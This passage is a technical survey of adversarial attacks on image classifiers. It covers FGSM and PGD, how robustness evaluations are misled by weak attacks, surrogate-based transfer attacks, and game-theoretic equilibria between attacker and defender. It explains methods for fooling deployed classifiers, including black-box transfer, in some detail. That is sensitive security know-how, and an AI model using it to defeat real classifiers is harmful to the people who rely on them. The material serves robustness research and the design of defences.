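Qin and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on γ and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. Under the weakest of their three attacks, apparently 20 sign steps, the penalised network had an accuracy of 54.24% and the adversarially trained one 56.76%. Under the strongest attack, which targets every wrong label, the penalised network had 51.13% and the other 48.79%. Accuracy fell by about three points between the two attacks for the penalised network, whose loss is more linear, and by about eight for the other, so the weak attack gave the wrong ranking. Since this can happen even with a 20-step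 attack, comparing two defences by their accuracy under FGSM is riskier still.

### What an FGSM test can establish

A successful FGSM attack proves that the classifier can be fooled within the budget, since anyone can run it on the altered image and see that the label is wrong. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because FGSM tries only one of the allowed perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that tested a defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so the 70% must reflect a weakness in the attack.

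The same argument applies to PGD. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) mentions that a model trained for ε = 0.5 was about 80% accurate against the PGD attack used in its training. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget could also have made all the images identical by changing every pixel to mid-grey (0.5).

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples. With ε = 16, it kept 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack but 1.5% under the multi-step version. Researchers usually attribute such gaps to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network. Defensive distillation, another defence of the time, trained a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks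 succeeded on every image.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* lists several simple checks for an unreliable attack. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size should reduce accuracy to zero. A flat accuracy curve is therefore a warning sign. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), one MNIST classifier's accuracy stayed consistent under FGSM at higher ε, and the thesis then tests with PGD as a stronger attack.

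### Current standards and remaining uses

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its accuracy, which takes into account other attacks that lower it further. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes accuracy under AutoAttack as the main metric in robustness benchmarks.

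Research on image-text models also relies on multi-step attacks. CLIP, a widely used image-text model, classifies an image by finding the text description that fits it best. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) calls CLIP highly vulnerable to small white-box perturbations and uses PGD to approximate the attacker's maximisation. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains robust versions for budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 and tests them with 100-step PGD, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and AutoAttack. FGSM might come close to these attacks at such small budgets, but the tests do not include it.

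FGSM remains useful when speed matters more than finding every error. It can expose a fragile model after one gradient computation, and a PGD attack that does worse than FGSM probably has a bug or a bad step size. Training is the main use that still depends on FGSM's speed. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) adapts pre-trained image models to new tasks using adversarial examples. With ε = 8/255, the Swin model was 1.04 to 2.08 points less robust after training with FGSM than after training with PGD. With ε = 4/255, the average loss of robustness was 0.39 points.

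Training a network from scratch with one attack step instead of ten also loses more accuracy under attack as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step. Under AutoAttack, the N-FGSM network was 2.5 points less accurate at the smallest of four budgets (44.43% against 46.95%) and 4.7 points less accurate at the largest (6.78% against 11.48%).

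## What if the attacker cannot see the classifier?

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters cannot compute a best response to it. Unless the attacker knows a dominant strategy, like the stripe in the toy game, they have to hope that a perturbation that fools one model will fool others too.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who knows what form the inputs take, but not the training data, the type of classifier or its parameters, and who cannot test inputs on the classifier. The attacker collects similar data and trains a separate model, the surrogate. The attacker computes a perturbation against the surrogate and submits the altered input to the real classifier, the victim. If the victim misclassifies it, the attack has transferred.

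### When a step on one model raises the loss of another

Let h be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original input and g the gradient of the victim's. FGSM on the surrogate gives δ = ε · sign(h). To first order, this raises the victim's loss by:

g · δ = ε × (sum of |gᵢ| where gᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign − sum of |gᵢ| where their signs differ)

If all the signs match, the rise is ε‖g‖₁, the same as for an attacker who knows the victim. If the matching coordinates account for a share s of ‖g‖₁, the rise is (2s − 1)ε‖g‖₁, which is positive when s exceeds one half. Errors in the size of the surrogate's slopes don't affect the attack, since FGSM uses only their signs.

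In the three-coordinate example, the victim has weights (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 0.6 and ε is 0.2. A surrogate with weights (1, −3, −0.2) matches the victim's signs only on the first two coordinates, so its FGSM perturbation lowers the victim's score by 0.5 instead of 0.7. The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.64, but the label stays the same. To change it, the attacker would need a budget above 0.24 instead of 0.171. If the surrogate had only the first sign wrong, its perturbation would raise the victim's score by 0.1 and help the defender, because the first weight makes up more than half of the total absolute weight.

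When a classifier has many inputs, a surrogate can help the attacker even if its signs agree only modestly with the classifier's. In the earlier 784-pixel example, FGSM on a surrogate whose signs match on only 60% of the pixels still moves the score a fifth as far as FGSM on the classifier itself, and more than five times as far as typical random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued more generally that a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε.

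Experiments support the link between similar gradients and transfer, some more strongly than others. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), this cosine almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred between several arrangements of one defence. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that greater similarity went with lower victim accuracy after the attack for every pair of surrogate and victim. But training the surrogate past the point of best transfer often barely reduced similarity, so something else must also matter.

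Demontis and colleagues linearise the loss and identify three factors that affect whether an attack transfers. Two of them, the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, already appear in the formula above. The third is how much the surrogate's loss surface varies. A complex surrogate's loss may have peaks caused by quirks of its training data, and an attack that moves towards one of them may not raise the victim's loss. In their tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler models typically made better surrogates.

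### Transfer in the 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network normally and another on FGSM examples, then tested each on FGSM examples made against the other. The entries are error rates on MNIST.

| Network used to compute the examples | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

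The ordinary network made less than half as many errors on examples computed from the adversarially trained network as on examples computed from itself. The adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on examples from the ordinary network than on its own. Assuming ε was the same throughout, FGSM computed on the trained network was not a best response to it for an attacker who counts errors, because the attacker could cause more errors by using the ordinary network, without seeing the trained network's parameters.

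Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that had fooled a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong digit 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this difference arises because the softmax classifier got more of the examples wrong. Counting only the examples each model got wrong, the rates were 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. These figures imply that about 65% of the examples fooled the softmax classifier and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

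Goodfellow and colleagues explain this agreement with the hypothesis that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. The softmax classifier's 84.6% agreement fits this well, since that classifier is linear. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. Choosing among the nine wrong digits at random would give 11%, but some digits look alike, so two unrelated models would agree more often than that. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network behaves partly linearly, and they concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain every transferred mistake.

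An attacker who knows only part of the defence can still do almost as much damage. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports attacks on an ensemble of twelve maxout networks. An attack computed on just one member gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for an attack computed on all twelve. The networks differed only in their random seeds, which makes transfer easier than it would be between less similar networks.

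An attacker with several surrogates can treat each one as a guess about the victim. Suppose the victim is model k with probability pₖ, and gₖ is that model's gradient. To first order, the perturbation with the highest expected loss is:

δ = ε · sign(p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …)

So one sign step on the weighted average loss is a best response to the attacker's beliefs, as far as the linear approximation holds.

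### Do more steps help or hurt?

Many small steps usually fool a network the attacker can see more often than one large step does, but Kurakin and colleagues found that examples made with one large step transfer better to other networks. They trained four Inception networks on ImageNet: two copies of version 3 from different random starts, a third copy with a different activation function, and one copy of version 4. They used each network to compute adversarial examples from 1,000 images, with ε = 16 out of 255, and tested them on the other three.

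| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate on all altered images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterated attack towards the least likely label | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. This favours FGSM, which fools the surrogate on fewer images, perhaps mainly those that are difficult for any network. The victim's error rate on all images avoids this selection, and by that measure FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks to a few percentage points. The lead is wider if an error counts only when the correct label is missing from the victim's five most probable ones. FGSM's error rate is then 22–30%, compared with 13–19% for the basic iterative method. The attack towards the least likely label fools its own surrogate at least 99% of the time, but it causes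 few errors on other networks beyond the roughly 22% they make on unaltered images.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested but did not test that iterated attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters. Several later results fit this. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the basic iterative method fooled hidden networks less and less often as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models, also found that attacks with fewer steps usually transferred better.

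*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traced how this might happen, using ten pairs of networks with the same architecture. After the first few steps, the gradients of surrogate and victim became less and less alike. When an image is altered to fool the surrogate, the victim will usually give the correct label a higher probability than the surrogate does. The cross-entropy gradient depends on these probabilities, so the two networks weight the labels differently. The next step then works less well on the victim, and the difference can grow. When Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate's loss gradient at the output with the victim's, transfer improved markedly.

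Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, dispute that FGSM transfers better than iterated attacks. Researchers often set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. With ten steps, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends 0.4ε from where it started, whereas FGSM would have moved it by the full ε. The iterated attack therefore uses a smaller perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed and added more steps, the iterated attack transferred better and eventually overtook FGSM. They point out that size can't be the whole explanation, because then no iterated attack could beat FGSM.

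*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks many attacks under the same conditions. The surrogate is ResNet-50, ε is 16/255, and iterated attacks take ten steps of ε/10. The last column averages results on seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average without the surrogate |
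|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

(These are misclassification rates, so they include images the victim would have got wrong anyway.)

FGSM still beats the plain iterative method here, but the benchmark uses the short schedule that Zhang and colleagues object to, so it doesn't settle their dispute. It does show that taking ten steps doesn't in itself prevent transfer, because an iterative attack beats FGSM once it uses momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one. MEF looks for altered images around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction, and OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations. Both make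 the attack depend less on the surrogate's exact behaviour at one point.

Attacking several surrogates at once can serve the same purpose. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes an ensemble attack that increased the cosine similarity between its surrogates' gradients and those of unseen models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, found that an ensemble attack transferred effectively. The study used FGSM as its single-step baseline.

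The number of steps can still matter for other kinds of data. On models that combine sound and video, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that attacks transferred less well as the number of steps grew, and that momentum only delayed the decline.

### A game against a whole class of classifiers

Transfer attacks work from a few surrogates and offer no guarantee about any other model. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, ask what an attacker can guarantee if it knows only that the victim belongs to some class F, such as all networks of a certain architecture. The attacker chooses a rule g that turns an input x with label y into an altered input within the budget:

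maximise over g: the minimum, over all classifiers f in F, of the average loss of f on the altered inputs

The order of moves is reversed from the white-box game. The attacker first commits to a rule, and the opponent is then the classifier in F with the lowest average loss on the altered data. A real victim is already trained and cannot adapt like this, but the assumption covers the attacker's worst case. Any victim in F will have an average loss of at least the value of the game.

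Bose and colleagues solve the game for linear classifiers with two labels and a max-norm budget of ε. Let w* be the weights that minimise the average logistic loss after subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. If no entry of w* is zero, the attacker's optimal perturbation of an input with label y is −yε · sign(w*). This is FGSM computed on w*, the classifier that does best under attack. FGSM on another linear classifier uses the signs of that classifier's weights, so it gives the same perturbation if those signs match the signs of w*.

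The earlier two-input example shows when the signs of w* and the ordinary classifier's weights differ. In that example, the second input predicts the label better but is easier to attack. If both inputs are normally distributed, ordinary training gives weights proportional to (1, 40). With ε = 0.05, w* is (1.9, 40). The signs match, so FGSM on the ordinary classifier is optimal in the game.

With ε = 0.2, w* is (1.6, 0), and the sign formula no longer applies because the second weight is zero. FGSM on the ordinary classifier and the optimal attack both move the first input by 0.2, but they move the second by different amounts. FGSM moves it by 0.2, which changes its average for the positive class from 0.1 to −0.1. The second input is still informative, but its relationship to the class is reversed. The optimal attack moves it by only 0.1, so it averages zero in both classes and gives a classifier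 no information about the class.

| Classifier, with weights | Accuracy without attack | FGSM on the ordinary classifier | Optimal attack in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (1, 40) | 98.7% | 7.6% | 64.0% |
| First input only, (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Reversed, (1, −50) | 6.9% | 98.4% | 61.7% |

No linear classifier without a constant term can exceed 78.8% accuracy against the game's optimal attack, whereas the reversed classifier gets 98.4% against FGSM. But training on unaltered data would not produce the reversed classifier. An attacker who expects a classifier trained on such data should prefer FGSM, which reduces its accuracy to 7.6%, compared with 64.0% under the optimal attack.

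Bose and colleagues address this by adding a term to the game that makes the classifier do well on unaltered data too, which effectively rules out implausible members of F. They say that giving this term some weight is essential for the most effective attacks in practice.

The best attack also depends on F, the class of possible classifiers. On a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, the optimal attack on linear classifiers shifts every point of a crescent by the same amount. Against polynomial classifiers, it pushes the corners of the crescents closer together. Enlarging F cannot raise the loss the attacker can guarantee, because it gives the defender more classifiers to choose from.

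There is no such formula for neural networks, and the attacker may need to randomise. Bose and colleagues train two networks against each other, one producing perturbations and the other learning to classify the results. They then attack networks that took no part in this training. With a ResNet-18 as the starting classifier and ε = 0.03125 on CIFAR-10, their attack caused a 93.8% error rate on VGG-16 networks. The best of four existing transfer attacks caused 77.4%, and the momentum attack 63.9%. Plain FGSM was not among the four, so the experiments don't measure how much the game improves on a single step against one member.

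An attacker who cannot see the classifier is still at a serious disadvantage when the classifier is adversarially trained. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, the attack from the game raised the error rate from 12.9% to only 21.6%. When the attacker can compute the network's gradient, FGSM with nearly the same ε causes about 44% error.

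## Is there an equilibrium that contains the attack?

A proof that FGSM is a best response to a fixed classifier does not establish a Nash equilibrium, which also requires a defence that is a best response to the attack. Pal and Vidal found such a defence for FGM, the Euclidean version of the attack, in a game that gives the defender very little freedom. If the defender can choose the classifier itself, the answer depends on what counts towards the attacker's payoff and whether the players can randomise.

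### A game in which both players move the input

Pal and Vidal define a game in which the score function f is fixed. The true label of an input x is, by definition, the sign of f(x), so the classifier makes no mistakes until the attacker acts. The attacker and the defender simultaneously add perturbations a(x) and v to the input, each with Euclidean length at most ε, and the classifier receives x + a(x) + v.

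The attacker can choose a different perturbation a(x) for each input, but the defender has to add the same shift v to every input, although it may draw v at random. Pal and Vidal restrict the defender in this way because practical defences often treat all inputs alike, and because a defender usually receives an input that the attacker has already altered, without knowing the original or its label.

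The payoffs depend on a linear approximation of the score around each input:

f_L(x′) = f(x) + g · (x′ − x), where g is the gradient of f at x

The attacker gets its +1, and the defender −1, if the two perturbations together change the sign of f_L.

Let s be the sign of f(x). The FGM attacker then plays a(x) = −ε · s · g / ‖g‖₂, which moves the input straight towards the linearised boundary. This formula uses the gradient of the score, while earlier ones used the gradient of the loss, but both give the same step when there are two labels.

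### Why FGM is a best response to every defence

Multiply the linearised score by s, so that a positive value means the label is still right. After both moves it is:

|f(x)| + s(g · v) + s(g · a)

The defender's shift and the attacker's perturbation appear in separate terms. Whatever v is, the attacker does best by minimizing the last term, and FGM achieves the minimum, −ε‖g‖₂. FGM is therefore a best response to every shift, and so to every random choice of shifts, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Pal and Vidal reach the same result geometrically. If an allowed perturbation changes the label, rotating that perturbation towards the FGM direction keeps the label changed.

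The defender can therefore plan for FGM alone. A shift v protects the input x against every attack if:

|f(x)| + s(g · v) − ε‖g‖₂ ≥ 0

Pal and Vidal call the set of allowed shifts that satisfy this condition the robust set R(x). These are the shifts that leave the input on the correct side of the linearised boundary and at least ε away from it. (A score of exactly zero counts in the defender's favour.)

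No robust set is empty, because if the defender moves x directly away from the boundary by the full ε, the second and third terms cancel and leave |f(x)|. A defender who could see each original input and choose a separate shift for it would therefore always win, but if the same shift must apply to all inputs, protecting one can expose another.

Let φ(v) be the share of inputs whose robust set contains v. Against FGM, the defender gets +1 on that share and −1 on the rest, which averages 2φ(v) − 1. The best shift, v*, lies in the robust sets of as many inputs as possible. Drawing the shift at random gives an average of such payoffs, which can't exceed the largest of them. So FGM and v* are best responses to each other, and the attacker's payoff in equilibrium is:

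1 − 2φ(v*)

The number φ(v*) is the robust accuracy under the best available defence. If it is 0, the attacker wins on every input, and if it is 1, the defender does.

The order of moves makes no difference here, unlike in matching pennies. If the defender commits to v* first, the attacker still plays FGM, and vice versa.

### Two inputs on a line

Suppose f(x) = x and ε = 1, with two equally likely inputs, 0.5 and −2. The linear approximation is exact. FGM moves the positive input down by 1 and the negative one up by 1. Without a defence, this changes the first label (0.5 − 1 = −0.5) but not the second (−2 + 1 = −1).

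The input 0.5 keeps its label under attack if 0.5 + v − 1 ≥ 0, so its robust set runs from 0.5 to 1. For −2 the condition is 2 − v − 1 ≥ 0, which every allowed shift satisfies. Any shift from 0.5 to 1 therefore protects both inputs. With v = 0.75, the inputs end at 0.25 and −0.25 after the attack and keep their labels. Here φ(v*) = 1 and the attacker's payoff is −1.

If −2 is replaced with −1.2, that input's robust set runs only from −1 to 0.2 and no longer overlaps with the other. The defender can protect either input but not both, so φ(v*) = ½ and the value is 0. A compromise shift of 0.3 protects neither input, which is worse than protecting one. No shift does better than doing nothing, because v = 0 already protects −1.2.

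Against any linear classifier w · x + b, adding v to every input has the same effect as adding w · v to the constant b, so the defender can only move the threshold. By moving it as far as the budget allows, the defender can protect every input of one class, though possibly at the expense of the other. So φ(v*) is at least the share of the larger class, and the attacker's payoff against a linear classifier never exceeds 0. In a network, the gradients at different inputs point in different directions, and this lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

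### The test on handwritten digits

The defender would need to know the whole data distribution to compute v*, so Pal and Vidal estimate v* from a sample. Each sampled input contributes one linear inequality in v, and they look for the v that satisfies as many of these as possible. Each inequality adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so to search by gradient steps they replace that jump with a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

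They also bound the expected error in estimating φ from n inputs with m coordinates by 4√(m log n / n). The bound shrinks slowly as n grows. With 784 pixels and all 60,000 MNIST training images, it is still about 1.5, which is uninformative because φ lies between 0 and 1 and the error therefore can't exceed 1.

The most detailed experiment uses a four-layer convolutional network that separates zeros from ones in MNIST. Pal and Vidal measured each accuracy on both the real network and its linear approximation around each image.

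| Attack | Defence | Accuracy, real network | Accuracy, linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FGM | None | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| PGD | None | 47.7% | 85.6% |
| FGM | Shift | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| PGD | Shift | 75.1% | 99.1% |

FGM does more damage than PGD on the linearised network, with or without the defence, but less on the real network. PGD adapts to the curvature of the real network's score, so its final perturbation no longer points along the gradient at the original image. The linearised network has that same gradient everywhere, so a perturbation that points in another direction does less damage for the same budget.

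FGM's lead in the last column follows from the proof for any network, however nonlinear, so it is not evidence that the model fits. The middle column does test the fit, and there the pair is not in equilibrium, because an attacker can raise its payoff from about −0.91 to −0.50 by switching from FGM to PGD with the shift in place.

The PGD figures may overstate how well the defence works. Each of the ten steps in Pal and Vidal's version has the full length ε, and their formula takes the sign of the score at the current point. Read literally, this means that once an image's label has changed, the next step pushes the image back towards the boundary. A more careful attack might lower the 75.1% further.

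Zeros and ones are also a favourable case. The shift raised linearised accuracy under FGM from 48.3% to 94.5% for this pair, but from 53.3% to 71.2% on average over all 45 pairs of digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the average rose from 47.4% to 67.4%. These averages cover only the linearised networks.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted Pal and Vidal's paper and published its four reviews. One reviewer found the optimality of FGM unsurprising, since FGM was designed as the best attack on a linear model and the game also uses a linear model to score the players. The reviewer pointed to the 37.9-point gap between the real and linearised accuracies under PGD and doubted that such a payoff means much. That objection seems right, and the table supports it. The proof does add that FGM stays optimal when the defender shifts the inputs too, a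 case the original derivation doesn't cover.

Pal and Vidal defend the linear approximation by reproducing plots of a CIFAR-10 network's decisions around randomly chosen images, in which the boundary looks nearly straight. They also argue that the approximation fails only near places where pieces of a ReLU network's boundary meet, and that these places have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. A second reviewer replied that the relevant region is everything within 2ε of such a place, which does have volume. In a plane, for instance, a corner is a point with no area, but the disc of radius 2ε around it has an area of 4πε². Pal and Vidal responded that how to check whether an image lies far from every corner is an open research question.

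A third reviewer noticed that the approximation can also fail without a corner, when two parallel boundaries enclose a narrow class. The function f(x) = 0.7 − |x| is positive only between −0.7 and 0.7. Suppose the only input is 0.2 and ε = 1. The slope at 0.2 is −1, so the linear approximation has a single boundary, at 0.7. FGM moves the input up by 1, to 1.2. The defender's shift of −0.8 brings it back to 0.4, which is below 0.7, so the defender wins the linearised game.

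On the real classifier, an attacker who expects that shift moves the input down by 1 instead, and it lands at −1.6, beyond the other boundary. The defender would then prefer a shift of +0.8, and the attacker would go back to moving up. One of the attacker's two full moves succeeds against any shift, because they land 2 apart and the positive region is only 1.4 wide. But the defender can exactly cancel any given attack, so no pair of definite moves is stable. The game is therefore matching pennies again, and FGM is no longer dominant.

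The defence's name also drew a complaint. "Randomized smoothing" normally means adding Gaussian noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, and a reader of the paper's abstract would expect that. Pal and Vidal's defence instead draws v uniformly from the shifts that tie for the highest φ, and they state in a footnote to the published version that the noise is not isotropic. They regard the difference as a finding, because it suggests fitting the noise to the classifier. But the randomness doesn't help the defender in their game, because the attacker has a dominant strategy. They remark later in the paper that a single fixed v* does equally well.

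The most basic objection was that the defender can't retrain the classifier. The reviewer who raised the point about volume could not imagine a practical situation in which both sides may only alter the image. Pal and Vidal answered that they had deliberately avoided the case of a publicly released classifier, because a fair contest needs constraints that stop either player from always winning. The reviewer read this answer and still recommended rejection. The reviewer who had raised the parallel boundaries disagreed with the others on this point and called the game a decent first step, since some real defences do preprocess inputs.

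Two reviewers also questioned the single shift. Median filters and other denoising methods change each image according to its content, and a defender who doesn't know the true label can still react to where an input lies. As a next step, Pal and Vidal suggested letting v be a linear function of the input. The meta-reviewer called their contribution mainly theoretical and found the justification for some assumptions unconvincing.

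### When the defender chooses the classifier

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give the defender much more power by letting it choose any classifier that returns the sign of a continuous function. The attacker moves each input by at most ε, and its payoff is the classifier's error rate.

This game can have an equilibrium without any randomisation, and Pinot and colleagues illustrate one with two bell curves on a line. For example, suppose positive inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and negative inputs follow one with mean −2, both with standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. Without an attack, the best classifier has its threshold at 0 and an error rate of 2.3%. With ε = 0.5, FGSM moves every positive input down by 0.5 and every negative input up by 0.5. The means are now 1.5 and −1.5, the best threshold is still 0, and the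 error rate is 6.7%. Neither player can gain by switching, so FGSM and this classifier are in equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and pathological because the attacker moves inputs for no benefit. For example, it moves a positive input from 3 to 2.5, where the classifier still labels it correctly. They therefore penalize the attacker by a constant λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. In their first theorem, they prove that with either penalty, however small λ is, a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack can't form an equilibrium.

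The bell curves show why. An attacker that is penalized for every input it moves will move only those whose classification it can change. With the threshold at 0, these are the positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0. The attacker pushes them across the threshold, and the error rate is again 6.7%. But now every input between 0 and 0.5 is negative, and every input between −0.5 and 0 is positive. The defender's best response is to reverse its labels in those two strips, which cuts the error rate on the attacked data to 0.6%. The attacker then has a new set of vulnerable inputs and can raise the reversed classifier's error rate to 15.9%.

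Without a penalty, moving every input and moving only the vulnerable ones are both best responses to the threshold, since each causes a 6.7% error rate. The threshold is a best response to moving every input, but not to moving only the vulnerable ones. Even a tiny penalty makes the attacker prefer to move only the vulnerable inputs, which destroys the equilibrium. FGSM is then no longer a best response either, because it moves every input by the full budget whether or not that changes a label.

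The second theorem says that a defender facing a penalised attacker can improve on any deterministic classifier by randomising. It keeps the original classifier with probability α and otherwise uses the best response to the optimal attack on it. With a penalty on the share of inputs moved, α has to exceed both λ and 1 − λ. For the bell curves with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the figures are:

| Classifier | Errors, no attack | Errors, unpenalised attacker | Errors minus penalty, penalised attacker |
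|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Reversed strips | 5.0% | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Threshold 80% of the time, reversed strips 20% | 2.8% | 7.6% | 3.3% |

The mixture beats the threshold against the penalised attacker because many attacks on it would succeed too rarely to justify the penalty. It must do worse against an unpenalised attacker because the threshold is already part of an equilibrium. The guarantee also weakens as the penalty λ shrinks, and at λ = 0.01 the defender must use the original classifier more than 99% of the time.

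Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because the best attack changes once the classifier has adapted to the old one. This holds for their penalised game, but a defender who commits first can still have a best classifier when there is no equilibrium. That classifier has the lowest error rate after the attacker replies, even if the defender would prefer a different one after seeing the attack.

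Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks for images. The first, used 80% of the time, was adversarially trained, and the second was trained on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the mixture had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it had 80% accuracy, compared with 83%. Gains of this kind deserve caution because, as they acknowledge, the mixture comes with no proof of robustness. The attack also followed an average over two networks that were trained to fail on different perturbations, and such an average can be a poor guide to what would fool either one.

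### When both players randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when the attacker can also randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that one always exists, at least approximately.

Their introductory example has three points on a line. Half of the data are negative and are at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender considers two classifiers, f₁(x) = −x − ½, which is positive to the left of −½, and f₂(x) = x − ½, which is positive to the right of ½. Each misclassifies one group of positive inputs, so its error rate is ¼ without an attack. The attack raises this to 1. Against f₁, for instance, the attacker moves the negative inputs to −1 and the positive inputs at −1 to 0, and f₁ misclassifies the positive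 inputs at 1 even without an attack.

If the defender chooses f₁ or f₂ with equal probability, the attacker still fools it on all positive inputs by moving them to 0. The attacker can move each negative input left or right, but either direction works only half the time, so the error rate falls to ¾. If the attacker always moved the negative inputs to 1, however, the defender could switch to f₁ and reduce the error rate to ½. The attacker therefore moves each negative input left or right with equal probability, and then neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

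This holds only while the defender is limited to f₁ and f₂. A classifier that always outputs −1 would have an error rate of ½ under any attack.

FGSM fails against the coin toss. Suppose the attacker applies it with ε = 1 to the average logistic loss of f₁ and f₂. At 0 the two slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero and the negative inputs stay where they are. At −1 and 1 the classifier that is already wrong dominates the gradient, so FGSM moves the positive inputs outwards to −2 and 2, where the other classifier still gets them right. The error rate stays at ¼, as it was without an attack, whereas the best response would raise it to ¾. FGSM's single gradient step therefore does not find the equilibrium attack.

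The general theorem covers any classifiers and any bounded loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition, including the error rate if ties count as errors. Meunier and colleagues describe the attacker's strategy as a whole distribution of altered inputs, in which every input has moved by at most ε. The expected loss is then linear in the attacker's distribution and also in the defender's distribution over classifiers. The attacker's set of options is convex and, in the technical sense that guarantees a maximum, compact. These properties are enough to show that the order of moves doesn't affect the value:

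lowest loss the defender can guarantee by committing first = highest loss the attacker can guarantee by committing first

The attacker always has a strategy that attains its side of this equation, but the defender may only be able to find mixtures of classifiers that come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The equilibrium is therefore approximate in general. It is exact if an optimal mixture exists, which is always the case when the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers.

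Against any fixed mixture, the attacker also has a deterministic best response, which moves each input to a single point. The attacker needs to randomise only to keep the defender from exploiting a predictable attack.

The defender doesn't always need to randomise. Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves doesn't matter even for deterministic classifiers if the set of parameters is convex and the loss is convex in the parameters. Linear classifiers with a logistic loss meet these conditions, as does the linear game with a hinge loss that Balcan and colleagues analyse, but deep networks don't. The convex case is of limited use to a defender who cares about errors, because earlier work that Meunier and colleagues cite found that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate under attack.

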